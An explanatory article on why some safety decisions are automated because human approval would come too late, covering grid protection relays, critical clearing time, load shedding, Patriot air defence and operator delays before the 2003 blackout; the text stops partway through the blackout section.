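# When human approval is too slow to be safe: power-grid protection, missile defence and trading halts

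## Why can waiting for a person's approval be dangerous?

Some machines act without human approval because a person would take too long to approve the action safely. Equipment that protects power lines from short circuits is a clear example. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that shields equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in eastern North America, and automatic equipment cut off the resulting short circuit in 42 milliseconds.

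Protective relays measure current and voltage, and when they detect a fault, they order a line breaker (the heavy switch that disconnects a line) to open. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, control equipment then reconnected the line several times in case the fault had gone. The fault was still there, so the relays had the line disconnected again each time. None of the six short circuits lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

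Nine years earlier, on 7 April 2015, an arrester also failed at a substation near Washington, DC, but that time the protection did not isolate the fault. Cummings (2015), in *Washington, DC Area Low Voltage Disturbance*, describes a severe and prolonged drop in voltage and the loss of 532 megawatts of demand. A short circuit from one conductor to earth in a substation will eventually spread to the other conductors if nothing clears it (*System Disturbance and Blackout Analysis*, IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2023).

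Missile defence and stock exchanges have the same problem. An interceptor launched too late misses its target, and a trading halt does little good after a crash. People in all three fields have had to work out which decisions they must leave to machines.

### The basic terms

*Approval latency* is the time between when a machine is ready to act and when a person authorises the action. The *time budget* is the time from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm. Suppose the harm will come ten seconds after the first sign of danger and the remedy takes three seconds to work. The time budget is then seven seconds. If the machine takes two seconds to detect the danger and prepare the action, the person has five seconds to approve it. An approval that takes six seconds comes too late to prevent the harm, even if the person's judgement is sound.

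A person is *in the loop* when the machine acts only after that person approves, and *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the person stops it. The loop is the circuit from displays to operator to controls to the controlled equipment, and back to the displays. *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), describes air defence in these terms.

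A *false action* happens when the machine acts although there is no danger, or acts against the wrong object, as when a relay disconnects a healthy line. A *missed action* happens when the danger is real but action comes too late or not at all, as with the uncleared fault near Washington. Requiring approval makes false actions less likely but missed actions more likely, and how much more likely depends largely on how fast people decide.

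### How long a human decision takes

Any decision of this kind has four steps: detect that something has happened, identify it, decide what to do, and act. Laboratory tests can add the steps one at a time.

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested people on a task that involved almost nothing except detecting and acting. They asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for delays in the screen and mouse. Detection alone took about 131 milliseconds. The average is close to the minimum because the participants had practised, had nothing to identify, and knew that the next target would appear within two seconds, whereas an operator hours into a quiet shift has none of those advantages.

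Having to identify a stimulus adds to the reaction time. BioNumbers' *Reaction time* gives averages from a 1968 book of 220 milliseconds for a simple reaction and 384 when the person must first recognise the stimulus. Choosing between responses adds more. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*) ran a companion test in which 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for a blue F or for either letter in orange. The average rose to 550 milliseconds, and 6.5 per cent of responses were wrong. People responded more slowly to letters that resembled the blue P, taking about 575 milliseconds when a letter shared its colour or shape and 527 when it shared neither.

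Outside the laboratory, a choice takes seconds. The best-measured example comes from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators, and found an average of 2.72 seconds between the warning or hazard and the driver's intervention. Averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers took longer when they had more time to respond, and partly because of what they were doing. Holding a device such as a phone, for example, added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, so figures from repeated trials understate how long someone would take in a real emergency that happens only once.

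If a designer sets the time budget by the mean take-over time, many people will also respond too late. Individual times varied more where the mean was long. Warnings shorten take-over times, though reviewers disagree on how much. Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 seconds, while the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, attributes a 64.7 per cent reduction to alerts.

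Decisions take longer still when several people must consult, though the evidence for this comes from single cases rather than experiments. US Airways Flight 1549 lost nearly all thrust in both engines over New York in January 2009. In later simulations, the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, allowed 35 seconds for a crew to recognise the loss and choose a course.

During a grid emergency in Texas in February 2021, operators had only minutes to act. Power plants failed in a winter storm, and the frequency of the state's grid, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4. The grid could stay below that level for only nine minutes before a statewide blackout became imminent, according to Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). The operator had already ordered 2,000 megawatts of demand off the system. It then ordered off another 3,000 megawatts,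 which held the frequency up for only seconds. The frequency was below the threshold for a total of four minutes and 23 seconds, according to S&P Global (2021), so people made those decisions with about half of the nine minutes to spare.

The table compares these times with figures for three machines. The figure for a trading engine, the computer that matches buyers with sellers on an exchange, is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figure for a close-in gun, a last defence against incoming missiles, is a simple calculation for a missile flying at 300 metres a second.

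| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A trading engine matches an order | under 0.001 seconds | order of magnitude |
| Relays and line breakers clear a short circuit | 0.042 to 0.066 seconds | NERC |
| A person presses a button when a target appears | 0.21 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| A person chooses between two buttons | 0.55 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| A driver takes over from an automated car | 2.7 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
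| A missile crosses the last 1.5 kilometres to a close-in gun | 5 seconds | arithmetic |
| Two pilots recognise a double engine failure and choose a course | 35 seconds | NTSB allowance |
| Texas operators bring the grid back above 59.4 hertz | 4 minutes 23 seconds | S&P Global |

The longest of the six short circuits in 2024 ended in half the time a person needs just to detect a target on a screen, so no training or better display could let a person approve the response in time. With the gun, a person would have five seconds. That is longer than most drivers need to take over control of a car, so an alert crew member might have time to approve or refuse, but almost no time to check first.

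### Missed deadlines and late corrections

Delay does harm in two ways, and the simpler is that the deadline for acting passes. The investigation of Flight 1549, which came down on the Hudson River, gives a rough measure of this. In April 2009, the NTSB had pilots fly the engine failure in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. They landed successfully in eight of 15 runs when they turned towards an airport at once, but the one attempt made after a 35-second delay failed.

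A single delayed run is weak evidence, and the simulator pilots knew what was coming. Still, the result makes sense because a gliding aircraft loses height every second, and the runway goes out of reach while the crew is still working out what has happened. No machine was waiting for permission on that flight, but time spent thinking leaves less time to act, just as waiting for approval does.

The other kind of harm can occur without a deadline, wherever a person or a machine continuously makes corrections, as in steering a car or holding a voltage steady. Suppose someone tries to stop a playground swing by pushing against its motion. A push that comes on time slows the swing. If every push comes half a cycle late, the swing has already reversed, so pushes of the same strength drive it higher. For a swing that takes three seconds to go back and forth, half a cycle is 1.5 seconds. For something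 that oscillates ten times as fast, it is 0.15 seconds.

Control engineers can calculate how much delay a feedback loop can tolerate from two numbers. The first is the *crossover frequency*, at which a disturbance travels round the loop and returns as a correction of equal strength. In a typical loop, slower disturbances return strengthened and faster ones return weakened. The crossover frequency is roughly the speed at which the loop works.

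The second number, the *phase margin*, concerns timing. Engineers express delay as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A correction that arrives 180 degrees late, or half a cycle, reinforces the disturbance it should cancel. The teaching notes *Stability margins* define the phase margin as the additional lag the loop can tolerate at its crossover frequency before it reaches that point.

A fixed delay adds little lag to a slow oscillation and a great deal to a fast one, because the added lag equals the delay multiplied by the frequency. The loop reaches its limit when the added lag has used up the phase margin. The companion notes *Delay and delay margin* derive the result:

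maximum delay = phase margin / crossover frequency

Here the phase margin is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) and the frequency is in radians per second. The textbook *Process Control* recommends a phase margin of at least 60 degrees (1.05 radians). At that margin, a loop that works at 1 radian per second, or one cycle in about six seconds, tolerates about 1 second of added delay (1.05 / 1), while a loop that works at 10 radians per second tolerates about 0.1 second (1.05 / 10).

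People would struggle to meet these limits, given the response times above. Someone who needs 2.7 seconds to take over would destabilise both loops. A prepared person choosing between two buttons could just about respond in time for the slow loop, but even a simple reaction takes twice the delay that the fast loop permits.

Stronger corrections leave even less time for delay. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a control loop tolerates a delay of 3.49 seconds. Making its corrections ten times stronger raises the crossover frequency from 0.5 to 5 radians per second and lowers the phase margin from 100 to 85 degrees, which cuts the tolerable delay to 0.296 seconds. The formula assumes that the loop responds in proportion to its input and does not change over time. Markets and air battles meet neither condition, so for them the formula indicates the direction of the effect but does not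 give a usable number.

### Approving, vetoing and deciding in advance

A person can stay involved without having to approve each action. The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 10, it acts without regard to the operator.

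Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when an overloaded operator does nothing. A level 5 system fails to act because it needs approval, while a level 6 system acts unless vetoed and may do so when it shouldn't. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has both modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

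Human response times in the table still matter when the operator has a veto instead of an approval. If the machine holds its action for three seconds so that the operator can object, those three seconds come out of the time budget, just as an approval would. If it acts at once and permits an abort afterwards, it loses no time, but this works only for actions that someone can still call off or undo. In either case the operator has to detect, identify and decide before the chance to object has passed, so a person who needs 0.55 seconds to choose between two buttons cannot use a veto window of half a second.

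In the remaining arrangement, people make the decision in advance, when nothing is wrong. Engineers choose the current at which a relay will trip, and an exchange chooses the fall in prices that will stop trading. They can consult, run tests and change their minds. When danger comes, the approval latency is zero because people approved the response when they chose the settings. However, they cannot judge in advance a situation that nobody imagined.

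The line fault of July 2024 produced such a situation. Some data centres in the area had controls that counted dips in the grid's voltage. Under a typical setting, three dips within one minute switched a centre to its backup supply until staff reconnected it to the grid by hand. Each attempt to reconnect the faulty line caused another dip. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid together and did not return for hours.

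NERC put the total loss at about 1,500 megawatts, which grid operators had not anticipated. Frequency and voltage rose, but not to dangerous levels. The settings protected the data centres as their owners intended, but their combined effect caused the problem, and no one had reviewed it. Power Magazine reports that the same kind of failure happened two years later on a larger scale.

### The chance to catch a mistake

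Waiting for approval also gives people time to notice if the machine is wrong. Faster action shortens that time, and a relay acts too quickly to leave any. Even in the two-button test, Woods and colleagues found that slower participants tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was modest.

The seconds that the crew of Flight 1549 spent assessing the situation may have lost them the chance to reach a runway, but they also kept the aircraft out of a risky manoeuvre. An automatic system that turned back at once, and flew as well as the simulator pilots did, would have failed to land in seven of 15 attempts, over a densely built city. The captain told the NTSB that a return to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice".

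The stakes are even higher with weapons. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit's equipment reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. An officer ordered the launchers to ready status, and Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order was enough to make it launch at the false track, and it destroyed a US Navy F-18.

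The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval from someone far away. Hawley judged that the order in effect removed Patriot from the fighting. No more ballistic missiles came within Patriot's reach during that campaign, so it did not show what harm the added delay could cause.

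## How do protection relays act before anyone could decide?

Power-grid protection relies on decisions that engineers make in advance. It usually guards against a *fault*, an unintended path for current, such as a short circuit between two conductors or from a conductor to earth. Many faults have trivial causes. Stolp (2023), in *ECE 3600 Protection*, mentions tree branches, birds and foil balloons, which the current destroys almost at once. But some faults outlast their cause. Lightning or a branch can start an arc, which ionises the air and makes it conduct, and the arc typically burns until the power goes off briefly.

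During a fault, there is little to limit the current, so it rises far above normal. The high current heats equipment and strains it mechanically, while the voltage nearby collapses. Quick disconnection limits the damage, but on high-voltage lines the tightest deadline is often set by the need to keep generators in step with the rest of the grid. A fault near a power station can stop a generator from delivering its power, and the generator can then fall out of step within a fraction of a second.

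### From short circuit to open line

Special transformers reduce the line's current and voltage to levels that a relay can measure. The relay compares the measurements with its settings. If the comparison indicates a fault, the relay closes a contact that connects the line breaker's trip coil to the station's battery, which can supply power even if the grid is failing. A spring or compressed air then pulls the breaker's contacts apart. An arc forms between them, and the current stops only when the breaker has put out the arc.

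Engineers measure these times in cycles of the alternating current, each lasting 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz. The table converts typical figures from *Speed of Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Kasztenny and colleagues, 2014).

| Step | Cycles | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Relay detects the fault | 1 to 1.5 | 17 to 25 |
| Line breaker interrupts the current | 1.5 to 3 | 25 to 50 |
| Total for normal clearing, as usually quoted | 3 to 4 | 50 to 67 |
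| Other line breakers clear the fault after one sticks | about 10 to 12 | 167 to 200 |
| Backup relays at another station clear it | not given | up to a few hundred |

The six short circuits of July 2024, which lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, were about as brief as normal clearing allows.

The relay uses most of its share of the time for measurement. It has to estimate the size and timing of a wave that repeats once a cycle, and Schweitzer and colleagues explain that an accurate estimate needs about one full cycle of data. Some relays use half a cycle and can trip in 8 milliseconds for a nearby fault, but their estimates are rougher, so engineers set them to cover a shorter stretch of line.

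Smaller delays also add up. *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* (Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras, 2015) reports that a conventional output contact takes 4 to 6 milliseconds to close, while a solid-state circuit needs about a hundredth of a millisecond. The fastest relays respond to the abrupt waves that a fault sends along the line. According to *Line protective relays suitable for systems with a high penetration of unconventional sources*, such relays have been in service since 2017 and routinely trip in 1 to 5 milliseconds. When one of them is used, the line breaker accounts for nearly all of the time needed to clear the fault.

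### How long a generator can wait

The *critical clearing time* is the longest a fault can last before generators fall out of step with the grid. A few lines of algebra are enough to find it in a simple case, where a fault blocks all the output of one generator connected to a grid so large that the generator cannot change the grid's voltage or frequency.

In normal running, the turbine feeds the generator's rotor as much power as the grid draws from it. The rotor turns at the grid's speed but slightly ahead of it, by an angle δ. Up to 90 degrees, a larger lead means that the generator delivers more power:

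Pe = Pmax sin δ

Here Pe is the electrical power delivered and Pmax is the most the connection can carry. The rotor settles at the angle δ0, where Pe equals the turbine's power P.

When the fault strikes, Pe drops to zero, but the turbine goes on supplying P. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, from an Indian programme of online university courses, explains that the turbine takes seconds to respond, whereas the electrical changes take milliseconds. All of the turbine's power therefore goes into speeding up the rotor. The *swing equation*, which is Newton's second law applied to the rotor, describes the motion:

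(2H / ω) × d²δ/dt² = P − Pe

H is the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the generator's rated power, which gives a number of seconds. A heavy rotor has a large H. The symbol ω stands for the grid's frequency in radians per second (377 at 60 hertz), and the powers are fractions of the generator's rating. During the fault Pe is zero, so the acceleration is constant, and integrating twice gives the angle after t seconds:

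δ = δ0 + (ωP / 4H) × t²

Once the relays have tripped the breakers and the fault is cleared, the generator can deliver power again. Because its rotor is now further ahead, it delivers more than the turbine supplies, and the rotor begins to slow. But the rotor is still turning faster than the grid, so the angle keeps growing. Beyond 90 degrees the generator's output falls, and at π − δ0 it is back to P, the power the turbine supplies. If the rotor is still turning faster than the grid at that angle, the turbine speeds it up again and the generator falls out of step.

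The rotor must therefore lose, before it reaches π − δ0, all the extra energy it gained during the fault. On a graph of power against angle, both amounts of energy appear as areas, and in the limiting case they are equal. If the fault clears at the angle δcr, then:

energy gained: P(δcr − δ0)

most energy the grid can take back: Pmax(cos δcr + cos δ0) − P(π − δ0 − δcr)

Setting the two equal and replacing P with Pmax sin δ0 gives the *equal-area condition*, which also appears in Rohini College of Engineering & Technology's *Critical Clearing Angle and Critical Clearing Time*:

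cos δcr = (π − 2δ0) sin δ0 − cos δ0

The critical clearing time is the time the rotor takes to reach that angle:

tcr = √(4H(δcr − δ0) / (ωP))

Suppose a generator with H = 5 seconds runs at P = 0.8 on a connection with Pmax = 1.6 both before and after the fault. Then sin δ0 is 0.8 / 1.6, so δ0 is 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians. The equal-area condition gives cos δcr = 2.094 × 0.5 − 0.866 = 0.181, so δcr is about 80 degrees, or 1.389 radians. The critical clearing time is √(4 × 5 × 0.865 / (377 × 0.8)), or 0.24 seconds. By then the rotor is turning less than 2 per cent above synchronous speed.

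The practised adults in the New Zealand reaction test took 0.21 seconds to press a button when a target appeared. A line breaker that takes two cycles adds another 0.03 seconds. So even someone waiting for this fault with a finger on the right button would miss the deadline by a few milliseconds. Someone who had to choose between two buttons would take more than twice the time available. Relays that clear the fault in four cycles leave more than 170 milliseconds to spare, which is enough for other line breakers to open if one sticks. Backup relays at another station might act too late.

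Other cases allow less time. *Power System Stability*, a compendium from KTH, Stockholm's technical university, works through a fault on one of two parallel lines. The critical clearing time is only 107 milliseconds, because the faulty line stays out afterwards and the remaining line can carry less power than the two together. A difference of 0.1 milliseconds can decide whether a generator stays in step. In an example from NPTEL, it does if its connection is restored after 0.253 seconds, but not after 0.2531 seconds.

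Heavier loading also shortens the critical clearing time. If the generator in the worked example ran at 1.0 instead of 0.8, the time would fall from 0.24 to 0.17 seconds. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (Mešter, 2026) reports the same pattern on a published test case, with times of 206, 180 and 154 milliseconds at 80, 100 and 120 per cent of rated load.

Grid companies have a commercial reason to want faster relays, because a line can carry more power when faults are cleared sooner. *Speed of Line Protection* cites a 1976 calculation for one line, in which clearing faults one cycle sooner allowed an extra 250 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per millisecond. But a company that uses the saved time to send more power gives up the safety margin the faster relay would have provided.

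A fault that blocks all output is close to the worst case. A fault on one of the three conductors can be left roughly twice as long as a fault on all three before it must be cleared, according to *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The derivation does not apply to wind and solar plants connected through power electronics, because they have no rotor locked to the grid's frequency. *A Unified Theory for Transient Synchronization Stability Analysis* (2025) extends the equal-area method to grids where such sources dominate.

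### Which line to disconnect

A relay must also disconnect the right line. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter from the 1950s, describes how engineers give each line, transformer and generator its own protected zone. The zones overlap slightly around the line breakers. A fault in an overlap disconnects more equipment than necessary, but engineers accept this because a fault in a gap between zones would disconnect nothing.

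An *overcurrent relay* trips when the current exceeds a set value. This test alone cannot locate the fault, because the same large current flows through every relay between the power source and the short circuit. Engineers therefore add delays. The relay nearest the fault has the shortest delay, and each relay closer to the source waits long enough for those nearer the fault to trip first.

An ABB relay manual on ManualsLib gives estimates of 15 to 60 milliseconds for a relay to operate, 20 to 120 for the line breaker to open and 15 to 60 for the waiting relay to reset. With the slowest equipment, one step of waiting takes 240 milliseconds before any safety margin, which is all the time the generator in the example has. These delays add up over several steps, which may be tolerable on local networks but can be far too slow near a large power station.

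A *distance relay* locates a fault by dividing voltage by current. The result is the impedance of the line between the relay and the fault, which grows with distance. Suppose a line has an impedance of 8 ohms from end to end. In normal service the relay might measure 133,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, which gives 133 ohms. During a short circuit it might measure 88,000 volts and 22,000 amperes. That gives 4 ohms, so the fault is halfway along the line.

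Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones. Zone 1 typically covers about 80 per cent of the line, and a fault there trips the line breaker without added delay. Engineers leave out the last fifth because a small measurement error could make a fault just past the far end appear to be on the line. Zone 2 extends beyond the end of the line and has a delay so that relays on the next line can act first.

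A relay therefore has to wait before acting on a fault in the last fifth of the line, unless it can exchange signals with the relay at the other end. This delay is too long for some generators. Basler, a manufacturer of protection equipment, gives the example of two new lines from a power station whose generators would become unstable if a fault lasted until zone 2 acted. Its solution is to add a second fast relay system.

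A *differential relay* compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If the two differ, current is escaping through a fault in between. Faults elsewhere don't create this difference, so the relay can act without waiting for other relays to act first. On a power line, the relays at the two ends need a communications link to compare their measurements, and a direct optical fibre adds only about a millisecond of delay.

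Distance relays can mistake other conditions for a fault, because voltage can sag and current can rise without one. If the voltage on the line above fell by half and the current tripled, the measured impedance would drop from 133 to 22 ohms, which could fall within a backup zone set to cover a long neighbouring line. Tziouvaras explains in *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances* (2006) that this can happen when generators swing against each other, and that modern differential relays on lines are immune to it. Relays that tripped in such conditions have helped blackouts spread. In 2010 the US energy regulator FERC approved a standard that requires owners to set relays so that they detect all faults without limiting how much power a line can carry (*Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, FERC, 2010).

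Backup relays act when the main protection fails. The GE Vernova chapter recommends placing them at a different station from the main relays where possible, so that a dead battery or a stuck line breaker cannot disable both. Backup relays have to wait long enough for the main relays to act first, and they disconnect a larger part of the grid when they act.

### The trade between missed and false trips

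Protection engineers distinguish between *dependability*, the certainty that a protection system trips when it should, and *security*, the certainty that it does not trip otherwise.

Making protection relays less likely to miss a fault usually makes them more likely to trip wrongly, and vice versa. Suppose that two relays each miss 1 per cent of real faults and trip wrongly in 1 per cent of the disturbances they should ignore, and that they err independently. If engineers wire them so that either relay can trip the line, the pair misses only 0.01 per cent of faults but trips wrongly in 1.99 per cent of those disturbances. If both must agree, the pair misses 1.99 per cent of faults and trips wrongly in 0.01 per cent of the disturbances.

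| Arrangement | Real faults missed | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two relays, engineers can reduce either failures to disconnect a fault or needless disconnections, but not both. Adding a third relay and requiring two of the three to agree before disconnecting reduces both errors, but costs more.

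Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010), in *Line Protection*, estimated missed faults and false trips for complete line protection schemes. They measured missed faults as the time each year when a scheme would fail to clear a fault quickly. For a basic scheme, they estimated about 22 hours a year and one false trip in 43 years. Doubling the scheme, so that either half could trip the line, cut the 22 hours to an hour and a half but raised false trips to one in 37 years. Two-out-of-three voting kept the time at an hour and a half and reduced false trips to about one in 1,100 years.

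The voting result depends on the three sets of equipment failing independently. Allowing for mistakes common to all three, such as the same wrong setting, raises the hour and a half to about ten hours. The figures come from employees of a relay manufacturer who estimated many of the inputs from experience, so the comparison between schemes is more trustworthy than any single figure.

Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability. The GE Vernova chapter advises accepting some unnecessary trips because failed or excessively delayed trips had caused far more of the major shutdowns than unnecessary trips had. Altuve and colleagues attribute the preference to the grid's spare capacity, since other lines can usually carry the load when a healthy line trips by mistake. That reasoning is weaker when the grid is already short of lines, because another false trip may overload the remaining lines.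 Altuve and colleagues say that attitudes are changing and that some wide-area protection systems now use two-out-of-three voting.

### Cutting demand and reconnecting lines

The grid can also run short of power, which disconnecting a faulty line does not fix. If a large power station drops out, the remaining generators supply the missing power from the energy in their spinning rotors. This slows the rotors and lowers the grid's frequency, at an initial rate given by the swing equation. On a 60-hertz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds and a shortage equal to 10 per cent of its generating capacity, frequency falls by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 5), or 0.6 hertz, every second. At that rate, it would reach 59.4 hertz, the level at which the nine-minute limit began in Texas, after one second.

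Automatic load shedding stops the fall by deliberately cutting off some customers. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect preselected groups of customers when it drops to set levels. Suppose the settings cut demand by 5 per cent of capacity at 59.3 hertz and by another 5 per cent at 59.0. The first cut comes after 1.2 seconds and halves the shortage, so the frequency now falls half as fast. It reaches 59.0 a second later, and the second cut restores the balance. The whole sequence takes 2.2 seconds, less than the average driver needs to take over an automated car. (The calculation leaves out the relays' own delays and the power stations' automatic speed controls.)

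Cutting load in steps avoids disconnecting more customers than necessary or driving the frequency too high. Engineers choose in advance which groups to disconnect, because nobody could weigh one district's claims against another's in two seconds. In Texas in 2021, the frequency fell slowly enough for operators to order the cuts themselves. Relays can also shed load when voltage falls too low, to prevent a voltage collapse.

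Automatic reclosing puts a disconnected line back into service. Many faults are arcs or are caused by objects that the current destroys, so the line can often be used again as soon as the air stops conducting. Stolp says that relays commonly reclose the line breakers after about a third of a second, so customers may notice only a flicker.

That third of a second can be too long for a generator with only one line to the grid. The generator in the NPTEL example had to be reconnected within 0.253 seconds, so it would already have fallen out of step. Parallel lines avoid this problem, and equipment that disconnects only the faulty conductor of the three can also avoid it.

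Reclosing is also risky because the fault may still be there. If it is, each attempt causes another short circuit, as on the line in July 2024. A relay can't inspect the line before it tries, so engineers limit the number of attempts. If the last attempt fails, the line stays out of service until people deal with the fault.

### The work that people still do

When a problem develops slowly, a relay may just sound an alarm and leave the response to an operator. The GE Vernova chapter explains that a skilled operator can sometimes correct the trouble without taking an important machine out of service. Where protection has to be quick and accurate, the chapter says it is unwise to rely on an operator, who will have other work to do in an emergency.

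For fast faults, people do most of their work long before the event. European rules require each grid operator to ensure that relays and line breakers clear dangerous faults within the critical clearing time. Engineers find that time by simulating faults near power stations, according to ENTSO-E. Seven of the nine operators in its survey assumed generators at full rated power, which makes the result cautious. They differed more on safety margins. Some added none, one approach added a fixed 50 milliseconds, and others compared the result with a standard figure such as 150 milliseconds. The calculation was accurate only to within 5 to 10 milliseconds.

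Departments outside the control room usually did those studies, some a month ahead and others years ahead, and conditions can change from what the engineers assumed. Mešter modelled a generator with a critical clearing time of 184 milliseconds, protected by equipment that clears faults in 80. The critical clearing time shrinks as the generator's load grows, and falls to 80 milliseconds at 1.61 times the reference load. Above that load the relays are too slow, even though they still work as designed. In the model, operators would have between 6 and 33 seconds' warning, depending on how fast conditions changed. Many control rooms already test hundreds of possible failures every few minutes, but the tests give only a pass or fail for the present moment and don't show how long a pass will last.

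Engineers also choose the settings and coordinate them between neighbouring companies, so that relays operate in the intended order. A North American standard described in Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024) requires owners to have a process for this. ORNL, a US government laboratory, identifies incorrect settings as the leading cause of unnecessary line trips. In an 18-month study of one utility, cited in *Line Protection*, incorrect settings and other human errors caused 45 per cent of incorrect operations, while relay failures caused 4.5 per cent. A mistake can go unnoticed in a relay for years until a fault exposes it.

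Testing is meant to find such mistakes before a fault occurs. It matters more for relays than for most equipment, because a relay may have to act only once in several years. In the model by Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, a basic scheme would be unable to clear a fault for 22 hours a year, or 12 with thorough testing at installation. Much of that improvement comes from their assumption that testing and later analysis of relay records would remove 80 per cent of setting errors.

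After a relay operates, engineers check whether it should have. Modern relays record the currents and voltages they measured, which makes it much easier to find the cause of a wrong trip. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* sorts a year of misoperations in western North America by cause. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that nearly 6 per cent of operations in the middle of the continent in 2024 were misoperations. A working group at NERC (2026) planned to publish, by the end of 2026, its first annual analysis written specifically for protection engineers.

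People still decide when to restore a line that has stayed out. Another hour without it is usually tolerable, but switching it on too soon could kill a repair crew working on it, so operators must follow strict safety procedures first. If the line joins two regions that have been running separately, they may also have to wait until the two are synchronised.

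## What did the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 show about human delay and relay error?

On 14 August 2003, a failure in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left an estimated 50 million people without electricity. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. In both blackouts, people acted too late or not at all, and protection systems disconnected equipment that the grid still needed. Operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent the collapse, while those in Spain had about a minute.

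### The hour before the 2003 blackout

The 2003 blackout started with overgrown trees. FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, was short of local generation that afternoon and was importing power. A line that carries more current heats up, expands and sags. At 15:05, a 345,000-volt line sagged into a tree, and relays correctly disconnected it. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, one of which touched a tree at 15:32 and another at 15:41. All three lines were within their emergency limits. Smaller lines then began to fail under the extra load.

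At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected Sammis-Star, the last large line bringing power into northern Ohio from the south-east. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), that was the last point at which anyone could have averted the cascade. Operators had one hour to prevent it after a line first touched a tree.

In the Task Force's simulations, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers' demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the 2003 blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load. By about 15:46 it was the only measure that might still have worked, and nobody took it. Even in the simulation the margin was thin. The cut reduced the current on Sammis-Star from 120 to 101 per cent of the line's rating and raised the voltage at the Star substation to 95.9 per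 cent of normal, just above the minimum of 95.

An earlier cut could have been smaller, because the amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed. The investigators also simulated dropping 500 megawatts of load before 15:41, and then another 500. They doubted that this would have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but found that it would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

FirstEnergy's operators did not know they were in trouble for most of that hour. Their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nothing warned them that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The two computers that ran the software then failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted one machine at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room,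 where the alarms were still not working. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, but the operators would have had to look for them screen by screen, and screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59.

FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings by phone. AEP, a neighbouring company, called at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but the operators had received no alarm for it and saw no problem. The Perry nuclear power station called three times, and in the last call, at 15:46, its operator warned that the plant was close to disconnecting. Until 15:42, nobody in the control room told the computer staff that the displays had stopped updating. The operators rarely told each other what they had heard, and one of them worked across the hall from the rest.

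MISO, which coordinated the regional grid, might have caught the problem, but its software for predicting overloads was not working for most of the afternoon. At first this was because an analyst who had been repairing it forgot to turn its automatic trigger back on before going to lunch.

Lack of authority explains much less, because under NERC's policies dispatchers at FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority and the responsibility to cut off customers if the grid was in danger. But they had rarely needed to use that authority. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, without simulators, and had never been through a major disturbance. The company never declared an emergency. Even a prompt order would have taken time to carry out, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send staff to switch off others.

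AEP recognised a line overload, and at 15:35 it asked PJM, the coordinator for its own area, to arrange a 350-megawatt reduction in scheduled power transfers. Such reductions usually take effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order. The line tripped six minutes after AEP's request, and the Task Force found that the reduction would have done little to relieve it anyway. The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines, which suggests it thought formal authority to do so was not enough.

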